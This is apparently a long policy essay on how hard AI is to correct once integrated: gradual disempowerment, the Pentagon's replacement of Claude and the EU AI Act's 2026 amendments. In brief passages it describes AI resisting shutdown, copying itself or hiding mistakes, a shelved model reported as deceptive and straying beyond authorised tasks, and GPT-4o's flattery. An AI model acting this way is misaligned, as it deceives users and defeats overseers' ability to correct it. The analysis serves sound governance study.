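Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of electric power, which shows how long organisations can take to adapt. Edison opened his first central station in New York in 1882. The economist Paul David wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for American factory machinery. Their share reached about half some twenty years later. Owners had built their factories around one steam engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, and they gained little by replacing the engine with a large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Managers and unions could still influence how factories used electricity long after engineers had settled on alternating current.

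The owner of a $50 billion data centre, like Insull with his generators, also has good financial reason to seek customers for every hour of the day.

But a factory owner in 1900 knew what electricity would do in 1920, whereas a manager who reorganises an office around today's AI model may find that the next model makes the new arrangement obsolete. Utilities had to run a wire to every building, while AI companies reached a billion people through phones and computers they already owned. Chips wear out far sooner than generators did, and most AI customers can choose among several suppliers, while Insull's customers had only one. Unlike dynamos, AI also does some of the work of designing its successors.

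Some of these differences make AI spread faster and others make it easier to change, so we can't tell from the comparison how much time there is overall to steer AI. The comparison is a fair guide to offices and factories but a poor one to models. Power supply needs no comparison, because data centres are customers of the electricity system that Hughes studied. The gas-fired stations now being built for Hyperion could outlast every model in use today.

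## Whether deep integration closes the window for shaping AI

Power stations and long leases could make AI hard to change, but people could also come to rely on it without any new equipment, by no longer doing certain work themselves. Many who call for early action have this danger in mind. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". Görgen (2026) cited it in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, whose full title ends "While the Decision Is Still Ours".

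### The argument in four premises

The case that integration will close the window has four premises:

1. Organisations are building AI into essential services and decisions.
2. Removing AI becomes more expensive as staff, skills and fallback systems disappear.
3. The people who could change AI come to depend on it or profit from it.
4. Past some point, nobody who is able to redirect AI will choose to do so.

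The American armed forces already fit the first premise, although most firms in the official surveys had not adopted AI by 2025.

The difficulty in the second premise can build up unnoticed. Suppose a benefits office has 100 people who can decide claims by hand, and would need 60 of them to manage without AI. It gives the work to an AI system and stops training newcomers, and a tenth of the remaining experienced staff leave each year. After five years only 59 are left, too few to go back. Claimants still get their decisions on time, so the office's results don't reveal the change. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly argues that when companies replace staff with AI, their visible output hides their dependence on human review, training and institutional competence. The loss is partly a budget decision, though, because training six new people a year would keep the number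 from falling below 60.

Skills can also fade in people who stay. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent a few months after. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

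On the third premise, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" made up of employees, service firms and infrastructure companies whose livelihoods require AI to keep expanding. This bloc resembles the coalition that defended the petrol car in Los Angeles. But Jedlička also expects an opposing bloc of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to AI. The third premise is therefore a reason to expect a political fight, but it doesn't establish which side would win.

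The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. American refiners and lead manufacturers profited from leaded petrol, and millions of drivers used it, but the government still removed it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to close this gap with a causal chain. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the ability to do the work and so cannot contest what AI decides, and the arrangement becomes irreversible. The early links are plausible, but the last is much weaker, because courts, rival parties or voters may still challenge an office that has lost its own skills.

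One of the examples in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* illustrates this. The paper argues that automated systems in policing, credit and welfare resist scrutiny and structural change once institutions have adopted them. But in 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights, and the government stopped using it. (The paper also says that this case led to the Dutch government's resignation, which in fact followed a separate scandal over childcare benefits.)

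### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why the fourth premise might hold even if AI did serious harm. It argues that governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people put deliberate pressure on them, such as by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. An institution that badly harms the public therefore damages something it relies on. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily overlook this second protection because nobody has ever lived without it.

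AI could remove people's ability to shape it through a series of ordinary decisions, without anyone planning this or any AI system seeking power. Firms that hand work to cheaper AI systems take business from firms that do not. Young people stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes them easier to replace. As wages shrink, households have less to spend, and companies give less attention to what they want. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. Automated police and soldiers do not refuse orders. Elections may continue while officials rely on AI to advise on, draft and carry out laws.

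Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to protect people from another shifts the burden onto the protecting institution. If a state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue.

Their main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so have less need to satisfy taxpayers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison and urges governments to tax the use of AI before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates its case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway also complicates the comparison, because it was already a settled democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has stayed one. This suggests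 that a state can remain responsive to its citizens without needing most of their taxes if its institutions are strong before the money arrives, which supports the case for preparing early.

Hughes explained resistance to change by looking at the people committed to a system, such as the chemists at Leuna. Those people also gave outsiders a way to influence it, because a system that needs chemists has to pay them, and they can strike, resign or change their minds. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a system that might need few committed people, while everyone else loses the labour, wages and taxes that once gave them leverage. Hughes's theory explains why mature systems are harder to redirect, and the paper adds that people outside them may also have less power to do so.

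Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, and suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. They concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

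### Would everyone lose power, or almost everyone?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that the process would disempower all of humanity. People would still own companies, land and shares after wages disappeared. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can use AI to invest it. Davidson accepts that this could concentrate wealth and power among a few, but he sees no good reason why the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies should lose control too, provided that their AI systems are honest and do what they want. They would have every incentive to prevent it, and such a small group could coordinate more easily. He guesses that a future in which all people lose power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong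 goals.

Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People without wages would therefore depend more on the state's goodwill at a time when it needed them less. He also doubted that formal authority guarantees real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. An institution's AI system might likewise end up serving the institution at the expense of the person nominally in charge. One of his co-authors added that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may not be able to.

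Another commenter objected to the comparison with kings, pointing out that Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was overthrown in a revolution. Later monarchs gave up power peacefully after everyone had seen what happened to kings who resisted. If the comparison holds, power would more likely pass to AI through open conflict than without anyone noticing.

Another of the same co-author's arguments, about most people's limited access to the best investments, has held up less well. He noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But ABC News reported that Anthropic began trading on the stock market in November 2026, so members of the public can now buy its shares. This addresses the legal barrier more than the worry about inequality, because people still need money to invest.

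Jedlička instead criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* as technologically deterministic, because its feedback loops only ever make things worse. People in it do not organise, strike or change their minds about AI, although people have often resisted new technologies in these ways. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. His examples of resistance vary in strength. He acknowledges that the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 had little lasting effect. American screenwriters did win contractual limits on the use of AI after striking in 2023, but their strike worked because studios still needed writers. Such resistance is strong evidence against a smooth decline that starts now, but weaker evidence about a time when employers could manage without the strikers.

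*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people may keep the vote, but question what voting would achieve once the government no longer needed voters for anything else. Nobody has observed such a government, so the disagreement is about how much weight to give the evidence from rentier states, only some of which hold elections.

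The most important dispute about timing is whether people can wait to act. Davidson thinks they can, because a gradual problem gives them time to see what is going wrong and they will have better AI to help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a gradual process would weaken the means of correction before anyone had reason to use them. This would worsen Collingridge's dilemma, since late correction would be difficult and the people who wanted it would also have lost influence.

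Even if Davidson's criticism is right, it offers limited comfort. If a few dozen people can still redirect AI, the window has not strictly closed, but almost everyone else has lost any part in the decision. His strongest point is that Kulveit and colleagues need to explain how even those last few people would lose control, but they need to show much less to argue that the public could lose it.

### Users who wanted an old model back

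Three recent disruptions show what people depend on today. The first came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, previously ChatGPT's main model, from the app. Some users had organized their work around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a friend. They could use GPT-5 immediately, but many did not want it. The next day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back, and it soon did so for paying subscribers. Outside developers never lost access to the older model.

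These users depended on the character of one model from one company. The episode partly supports the third premise, because customers made OpenAI reverse a decision. It also shows how a harm and a dependence can have the same source. That April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them excessively, and the model's warmth was one of the things people missed in August. But OpenAI succeeded in removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on its second attempt, in February 2026, after most users had switched by choice. It said then that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

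### Hours without a chatbot

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and the service other companies use to access OpenAI's models failed repeatedly for much of the day. OpenAI traced the fault to a routine update that disconnected many of its servers from the network. People who only wanted a chatbot could open a competitor's, but a company that had built its product on OpenAI's models could switch quickly only if it had prepared a second supplier. Companies that depended on OpenAI alone had to wait for the repair.

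On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude hard to reach at the same time. Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours. Having both AI companies as suppliers would not have been enough to avoid the disruption, because the two competitors both relied on Cloudflare, which few of their customers had chosen or even heard of.

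Neither failure lasted long enough to test the second premise, because an office can postpone its work for an afternoon even if nobody there remembers how to do it by hand.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The American government's dispute with Anthropic is a much better test. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and Anthropic announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The company forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The next day President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products, as Michigan Public's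 *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days, by 2 September.

Much had come to depend on Claude in a short time. According to a Reuters story carried by Air Force Times, staff used it to write software, search large datasets and support operations in the conflict with Iran. It was also part of Maven, a Palantir system that armed forces use for intelligence analysis and targeting. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows with Anthropic's coding tool, so it had to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

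Staff also had to change their habits. Scientific American notes that each model makes different mistakes, so people who had learned to catch Claude's had to learn another model's. Some tried to avoid the change. Air Force Times quotes a Pentagon technologist who said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement, and a federal information officer planned to delay it in the hope that the two sides would settle.

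In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). But within days a Marine Corps officer said his service would not use Claude in Maven at all, Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

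By 10 September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work, including everything on Maven, to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, when most of the work had already moved (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and switched to other AI models (carried in Spanish by Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). A Korean account of the BBC's report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

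The replacement therefore took about seven months, a month longer than planned and well under the contractor's estimate. This is strong evidence that integration does not soon make a particular supplier permanent. Many users objected, but they lacked the authority to keep Claude, and one official said that nobody wanted to end a career over it. The third premise matters most when the people who depend on a system also decide its future.

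The result is much less reassuring about dependence on AI in general. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and nobody in charge proposed doing without such models. Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake and proposed using several. Another official now refuses to look at work that staff have not run through AI at least once. During the transition, some people went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel, which they found slower. They could still do it, perhaps because Claude had been in use for such a short time. After ten years of staff turnover, fewer people might know how.

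### Does integration make AI easier to control?

Some effects of integration count against the closing-window argument. Wide use can reveal harms that tests miss, as Gans's model assumes. In one small example, OpenAI's tests did not stop an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but users noticed the problem within days. Users are less likely to notice a harm they enjoy, or one that leaves results looking as good as ever, like the lost skills in the benefits office.

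Integration also puts AI under existing laws. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic tool still answers to medical regulators, and an employer who screens applicants with AI is still subject to discrimination law. The Dutch court stopped SyRI without a special law on AI. Sector regulators know their field and can forbid a use without settling what to do about AI as a whole. But a medical regulator has little say over how a developer trains a general-purpose model, and no particular regulator is responsible for the effect that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues, a falling need for people across the whole economy.

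When customers can easily switch suppliers, no one company becomes indispensable, but each company also has less power to limit how customers use its product. The Pentagon wanted to remove Anthropic's restrictions, and it could insist because other companies had comparable models. If Claude had been irreplaceable, the restrictions might have survived. When suppliers are easy to replace, a lasting limit on military use would have to come from legislation or from an agreement that covers all of them.

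AI may also make it easier to leave old systems, including earlier AI systems. In *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (2025), Ziftci and colleagues describe how three developers spent a year on 39 migrations, which are changes that programmers have to repeat in many places across a large body of software. A language model generated 74 per cent of the code changes they submitted, and they estimated that it halved the time the work took. Such estimates can be wrong. In a METR experiment with early-2025 models, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But models have improved so much since then that the saving is probably larger now than in either study.

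Cheaper programming reduces one part of the cost of switching AI suppliers. It would have helped Palantir rebuild Maven, but it does much less to shorten a security review or teach staff a new model's weaknesses, and it cannot bring back people who have retired. It may even increase dependence on AI in general. A company that uses AI to rewrite its software can leave any one supplier more easily, but it may then need some AI model to maintain code that none of its own programmers has read closely.

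### What could become fixed

The cases suggest that customers will still be able to switch suppliers, and that developers will still be able to change a model's version, its tone and which requests it refuses. Such changes take between a few minutes and a few months, and are easier when customers have a second supplier ready. Rules for a particular use should also stay adjustable as long as a regulator has the authority and staff to enforce them.

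The decision to use AI at all is much more likely to become fixed, one kind of work at a time. Organisations that stop training people to do the work lose their alternative to AI within a few years, whichever model they use. Services that several AI companies share, such as Cloudflare's, could also become hard to replace, because no single customer has much reason to pay for a duplicate. Developers that have published a model's weights already cannot recall the copies.

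The public's leverage over companies and governments would probably be the slowest to disappear and the hardest to recover. No case has tested this yet, since employers and states still need people for most of what they do. But statisticians can check the argument against labour's share of American output, which has stayed near 60 per cent through electrification, the motor car and the computer. If the share remained there while AI took over much more of the work, the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe would look weak. A long and steep fall would mean one of the public's main sources of influence was shrinking, even if elections went on as before.

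## Keeping AI decisions correctable

Nobody knows which uses of AI people will regret in ten years. Collingridge thought decision-makers should expect to be wrong about such things and favour technologies that would let them discover and correct their mistakes. His advice applies equally to a hospital buying software and a parliament writing a law.

### What makes a decision correctable

Suppose a hospital group with 20 clinics wants an AI system to sort referral letters by urgency. The group could install one system everywhere under a ten-year contract and close the office where nurses now sort the letters. Or it could rent a system by the month, start with two clinics and keep the nurses.

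In Collingridge's sense, a decision is corrigible if people can find its errors and correct them quickly and cheaply. Suppose a hospital tries using AI instead of nurses to sort patients' letters in two of its 20 clinics. If urgent patients start waiting longer there than in the other 18, managers can see that something may be wrong and give the letters back to the nurses the next day. If the hospital switches every clinic at once, errors are harder to see because it can compare the results only with its own past.

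The control cost is the cost of the repair. Under the ten-year contract, it would include the remaining payments and the cost of hiring and training new nurses. Genus and Stirling explain that when nobody knows this cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because the buyer loses less if the choice proves wrong. Renting by the month may well cost more over ten years, and the hospital has to decide whether the freedom to leave is worth the difference.

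Flexibility means having other options ready, such as the nurses or a rival system that can read the same letters, but it does not guarantee that anyone will use them. A hospital gains nothing from having three other suppliers available if nobody checks whether its current system misses urgent cases.

A choice is insensitive to error if being wrong makes "little difference to the final pay-off". Suppose the full installation is worth 100 to the hospital if the system sorts letters well and minus 60 if it sorts them badly. A mixed arrangement, in which nurses recheck every letter the system marks as routine, is worth 85 in the good case and 75 in the bad one. The full installation is better on average only if managers are more than 90 per cent sure that the system works. Managers who can't estimate that probability can still see that the mixed arrangement won't hurt them much. This suited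 Collingridge, who distrusted such probabilities.

Controllability is broader than any of these. Genus and Stirling describe it as how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can influence a technology's direction. Even if the hospital fixed every sorting error, some patients might still object to a machine deciding who waits. They would need some way to change what the hospital uses AI for.

Collingridge took his general attitude from Popper's fallibilism, the view that any belief may turn out to be wrong, and his procedure from Lindblom's incrementalism. In 1959 Lindblom recommended small changes to existing arrangements, made by people with different interests who keep adjusting to one another. Together they notice mistakes that a central planner would miss. Collingridge drew from this the strict rule that society ought to avoid decisions it cannot take incrementally. Genus and Stirling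 think the rule also counts against heavy subsidies for a government's favourite technology.

### Corrigible decisions and corrigible AI

AI safety researchers also use the word "corrigible", but they mean an AI that does not resist when people try to switch it off, retrain it or change its goals. Nate Soares and colleagues explain in *Corrigibility* (2015) why this is difficult to achieve. A system that pursues a goal will usually do worse at it if switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this. The shared word is not evidence that these researchers took the idea from Collingridge.

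His term describes a choice people make, which depends on money, time and alternatives, while the safety term describes how a machine behaves. A benefits office could run on a model that accepts every shutdown command and still be unable to shut it down, because nobody is left who can decide claims by hand. Conversely, a laboratory might use an isolated computer to test a model that resists shutdown, and could end the experiment in a minute at no cost.

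The laboratory can correct its decision only while the model stays isolated. A model that copied itself to other computers could make the experiment impossible to end. A model that hid its mistakes would also make the decision harder to correct, because people would take longer to discover that something had gone wrong.

### Releases, suppliers, fallbacks and triggers

A developer can release a model to its own staff first, then to outside testers, then to a small share of customers, and then to everyone. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, so a developer that does it should do it last.

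Releasing a model to a small group first exposes common faults but misses rare ones. Suppose 1,000 testers each have ten conversations a day with a model. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will turn up about once a day. One that occurs once in 100 million will turn up about once in 27 years, but if a billion people used the model at the same rate, it would turn up about 100 times a day. Developers therefore also need tests designed to find rare faults, and a way to withdraw a model after its full release.

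In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Both faults make a model harder to correct. OpenAI found them while its release decision was still easy to change, because no customer had built software on the model and no users could demand it back, as they had with GPT-4o. The delay to OpenAI's product line was short, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

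This is good evidence that a developer can stop late in the process, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the next model were a year's work ahead of the model that would replace it, or if a rival had just released something better. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself.

Interchangeable suppliers give a customer flexibility, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude. They protect the customer less well against a fault that all the suppliers share, which could well happen when developers train their models in similar ways. A working fallback limits the loss even when every available model is unsuitable, but it has to be tested as well as planned. The hospital could have its nurses sort all the letters themselves one day a month, which would keep them in practice and show how long the work takes without AI.

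A company can also commit in advance to act on a test result, for example by promising extra safeguards if a model passes a certain level of skill in biology. The company writes the rule before it knows which product will be delayed, so it is freer to set a sensible threshold. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under such a rule. But a company can rewrite its own rule when following it becomes expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

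### The EU AI Act

The European Union tried to regulate AI early and ran into both halves of the dilemma. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that placed its heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. The proposal borrowed its method from EU product safety law. *A law for foundation models* notes that this method had worked well for stable products with a narrow purpose, such as toasters. Foundation models, which developers can adapt to many purposes, were still niche when officials prepared the proposal around 2019 and 2020. According to the Associated Press, lawmakers considered including general-purpose systems but were not sure how, or whether they needed to. Then ChatGPT "kind of boom, exploded", said Dragos Tudorache, who co-led the work in the European Parliament.

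The EU's national governments agreed in December 2022, only days after ChatGPT's release, that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties, so ChatGPT was not the only cause of the rules that followed. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* describes how political urgency shaped the next steps. Parliament proposed separate rules for foundation models in June 2023. The final deal in December 2023 gave providers of all general-purpose models some basic duties, with lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk.

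Lawmakers could make this correction at little cost because the act was still a draft and no company had yet spent money on complying with it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the act's approach to such models as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, though they doubt that the approach is future-proof. "Proactive" seems too strong, since Parliament wrote the rules after the product had become famous, but few organisations had come to depend on the models by then.

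The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages. Two years later, lawmakers changed several of the start dates. The European Parliament (2026) approved the changes on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and national governments agreed on 29 June. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. The article also warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause, and the dates support that warning.

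| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the practices prohibited in 2024 | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
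| A supervised test environment in each country | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By early December 2026, the bans, the duties for general-purpose models and the marking rules applied, but the high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 proposal did not.

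### Missing knowledge or resistance?

The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in standards, guidance and the establishment of national authorities. This is a different lack of knowledge from the one Collingridge described. Lawmakers already believed that AI could do harm in hiring or credit, but they lacked agreed technical standards for how a company could show that its system was good enough.

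The shortage was real. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's researchers, updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the documents in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Some delay would probably have been hard to avoid even if no company had objected to the rules.

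The rest of the amendment, which missing standards do not explain, looks more like a response to resistance. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take measures to support that understanding. The law cites complaints from stakeholders and the burden on smaller firms. It also moves AI in machinery to a separate set of rules and mentions competitiveness as an aim. However, a complaint about cost may also be accurate, and Collingridge wanted decision-makers to learn from such experience.

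The changes did not make the law much lighter for companies. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). In her view, they only gave the EU more time.

In November 2025, the Commission first proposed starting the high-risk rules once it judged that the standards were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates. Waiting for the standards would have rewarded anyone who delayed them, including the companies that help write them, even though it seems more adaptable than a fixed date. A commitment that depends on a test result can have the same weakness if the company it would restrict also decides when to run the test. If the rules were postponed again after the standards were ready,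 that would be much stronger evidence of resistance than the first postponement.

The new ban on sexual images went in the opposite direction. The European Union says the ban became necessary because such systems had come into wide use. Lawmakers could have known earlier how the harm occurred. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* mentions two cases that came to light before the act was final, one involving minors in the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023 and the other involving fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. But lawmakers could not have known how common the apps would become. The ban covers systems built to make such images and systems that foreseeably produce them without adequate safeguards. Whether safeguards are adequate depends on the best available methods, so the duty can become stricter as methods improve, without a new law.

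### What the delay makes harder to correct

A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new start date does not have to meet the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. The 2024 act already contained this exemption, but the amendment gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer's hiring software could stay exempt as long as its maker does not significantly change the design.

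This gives the maker a reason not to improve it. A company that finds a flaw in old software may have to choose between a small patch that keeps the exemption and a proper redesign that brings the full duties. The problem should be limited because companies replace AI models quickly, and few will want to sell a 2027 system in 2032. It could last longer in products that customers rarely replace.

The act also sets dates for its own review in *Article 112* (European Commission). The Commission must check the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. By August 2028 it must report on whether to add new areas to the high-risk list, and by August 2029 on the act as a whole. A law without such dates can stay in force long after people stop using the technology as its drafters expected. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives the example of a 1984 American computer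 crime law that, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with a spouse.

The 2026 amendment delayed the start of the high-risk rules but not the review dates. The August 2028 report is now due only eight months after the rules on hiring and credit begin, and on the same day that the rules for products begin. Reviewers will therefore have little evidence of how the rules work in practice. NESC's *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), a paper from an Irish government advisory council, recommends continuous monitoring so that evidence from real use keeps informing policy and prevents "technological or policy lock-in". This would help here because a review depends on the information collected before it.

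Some of that information should come from regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop AI under a regulator's supervision before selling it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* presents them as part of the act's answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Spain already has one, but other countries now have until August 2027 to set one up. The amendment partly makes up for the delay by allowing companies to test more kinds of high-risk AI in real conditions.

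### Bills in the United States Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three American proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

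The bills put more weight than the EU's high-risk rules on the period before release, when OpenAI was able to shelve its model with little loss. They would also let a regulator judge a model without waiting for a full set of technical standards. But much would depend on the regulator's skill and independence, and a mistaken refusal could keep a useful model from everyone. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, by which time developers may have replaced their models several times. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so states could keep trying different rules and learning from one another, though this would place some burden on companies that have to follow all of them.

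### When one mistake is too many

Learning from mistakes works only if people survive them, and it is harder when disasters are rare. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that most people and institutions that run systems such as nuclear power stations will never face a severe accident, so they can learn little from their own experience about how one might happen.

Engineers usually guard against failure by building several layers of protection and studying small failures before they become large ones. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, and they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million cases. If they share a weakness, they could all fail together as often as once in 100. AI developers should worry about this when they use one model to monitor another, because training may have given both the same weakness. Studying small failures depends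 on companies reporting them, which many are reluctant to do.

Under Collingridge's own rule, he would have advised against any decision whose failure nobody could survive, because society cannot take such a decision incrementally. The charge that he recommended trial and error for everything is therefore mistaken. But his advice does not help a government that accepts it while another country goes ahead.

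### Fast change and urgent problems

Trial and error also fails if developers replace a model before researchers have finished studying it. Researchers can partly avoid this by studying what persists, such as the training method or the way schools use chatbots. A government could also require developers to wait for the evidence before taking the next step. The SAFE AI Act contains a strong version of this idea, a power to limit how fast capabilities grow. Using that power well would require a reliable measure of capability, which evaluators are finding harder to produce as models improve.

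The opposite complaint is that small steps are too slow. Genus and Stirling raise it about climate change, and Chesterman makes a similar point about social media, where governments are struggling with harms after two decades of inaction. But a large measure can still be easy to reverse. After the Hatfield derailment, British railways imposed speed limits and could lift each one once engineers had repaired the track. A temporary ban on one use of AI could be lifted just as easily. Acting both quickly and reversibly is much harder when the remedy is to build something, such as a national electricity grid or a replacement for software that a whole health service uses.

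### Who pays for caution?

A company that keeps an old model available or holds back a new one bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people, and it may lose customers to competitors. One answer is to require every developer to wait for approval, as the MONITOR Act proposes, so that caution would not put any of them at a disadvantage to domestic competitors. Foreign developers could still gain an advantage unless the rule covered every model on sale in the country.

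Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that rivalry between countries makes the dilemma worse. Governments justify export controls, subsidies and limits on investment as matters of national security, and these policies make it harder for one country to learn from another's rules. Shen proposes stronger international law, closer ties between technical experts in different countries, and more capacity in each state to write its own rules. The ties between experts look the easiest to arrange. More rule-making by each state could add to the competition.

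Chesterman doubts that governments will coordinate in time. He argues that major international institutions have usually emerged after a catastrophe, as the United Nations did after the Second World War. In 2024 the UN estimated that only seven countries had joined all seven main international AI initiatives, and about a hundred had joined none. He also thinks that proposals for global rules too often say what "we" should do, even though a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. Governments still have power over those companies through markets, infrastructure and strategic supplies, so an agreement between the few countries that host frontier developers could cover most of the important models.

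Waiting for a catastrophe would be trial and error on a world scale, with the same weakness. The Montreal Protocol, which Chesterman treats as an exception, was also unusually easy to correct. Its members agreed to reassess the controls at least every four years in light of new science, and they can tighten limits on gases already covered without negotiating a new treaty. This is how its first partial cut grew into a phase-out. Countries could begin as modestly with AI, for instance by agreeing on common pre-release tests and sharing reports of serious failures. They would have less to go on than the ozone negotiators, who had measurements of the harm and substitutes in development.
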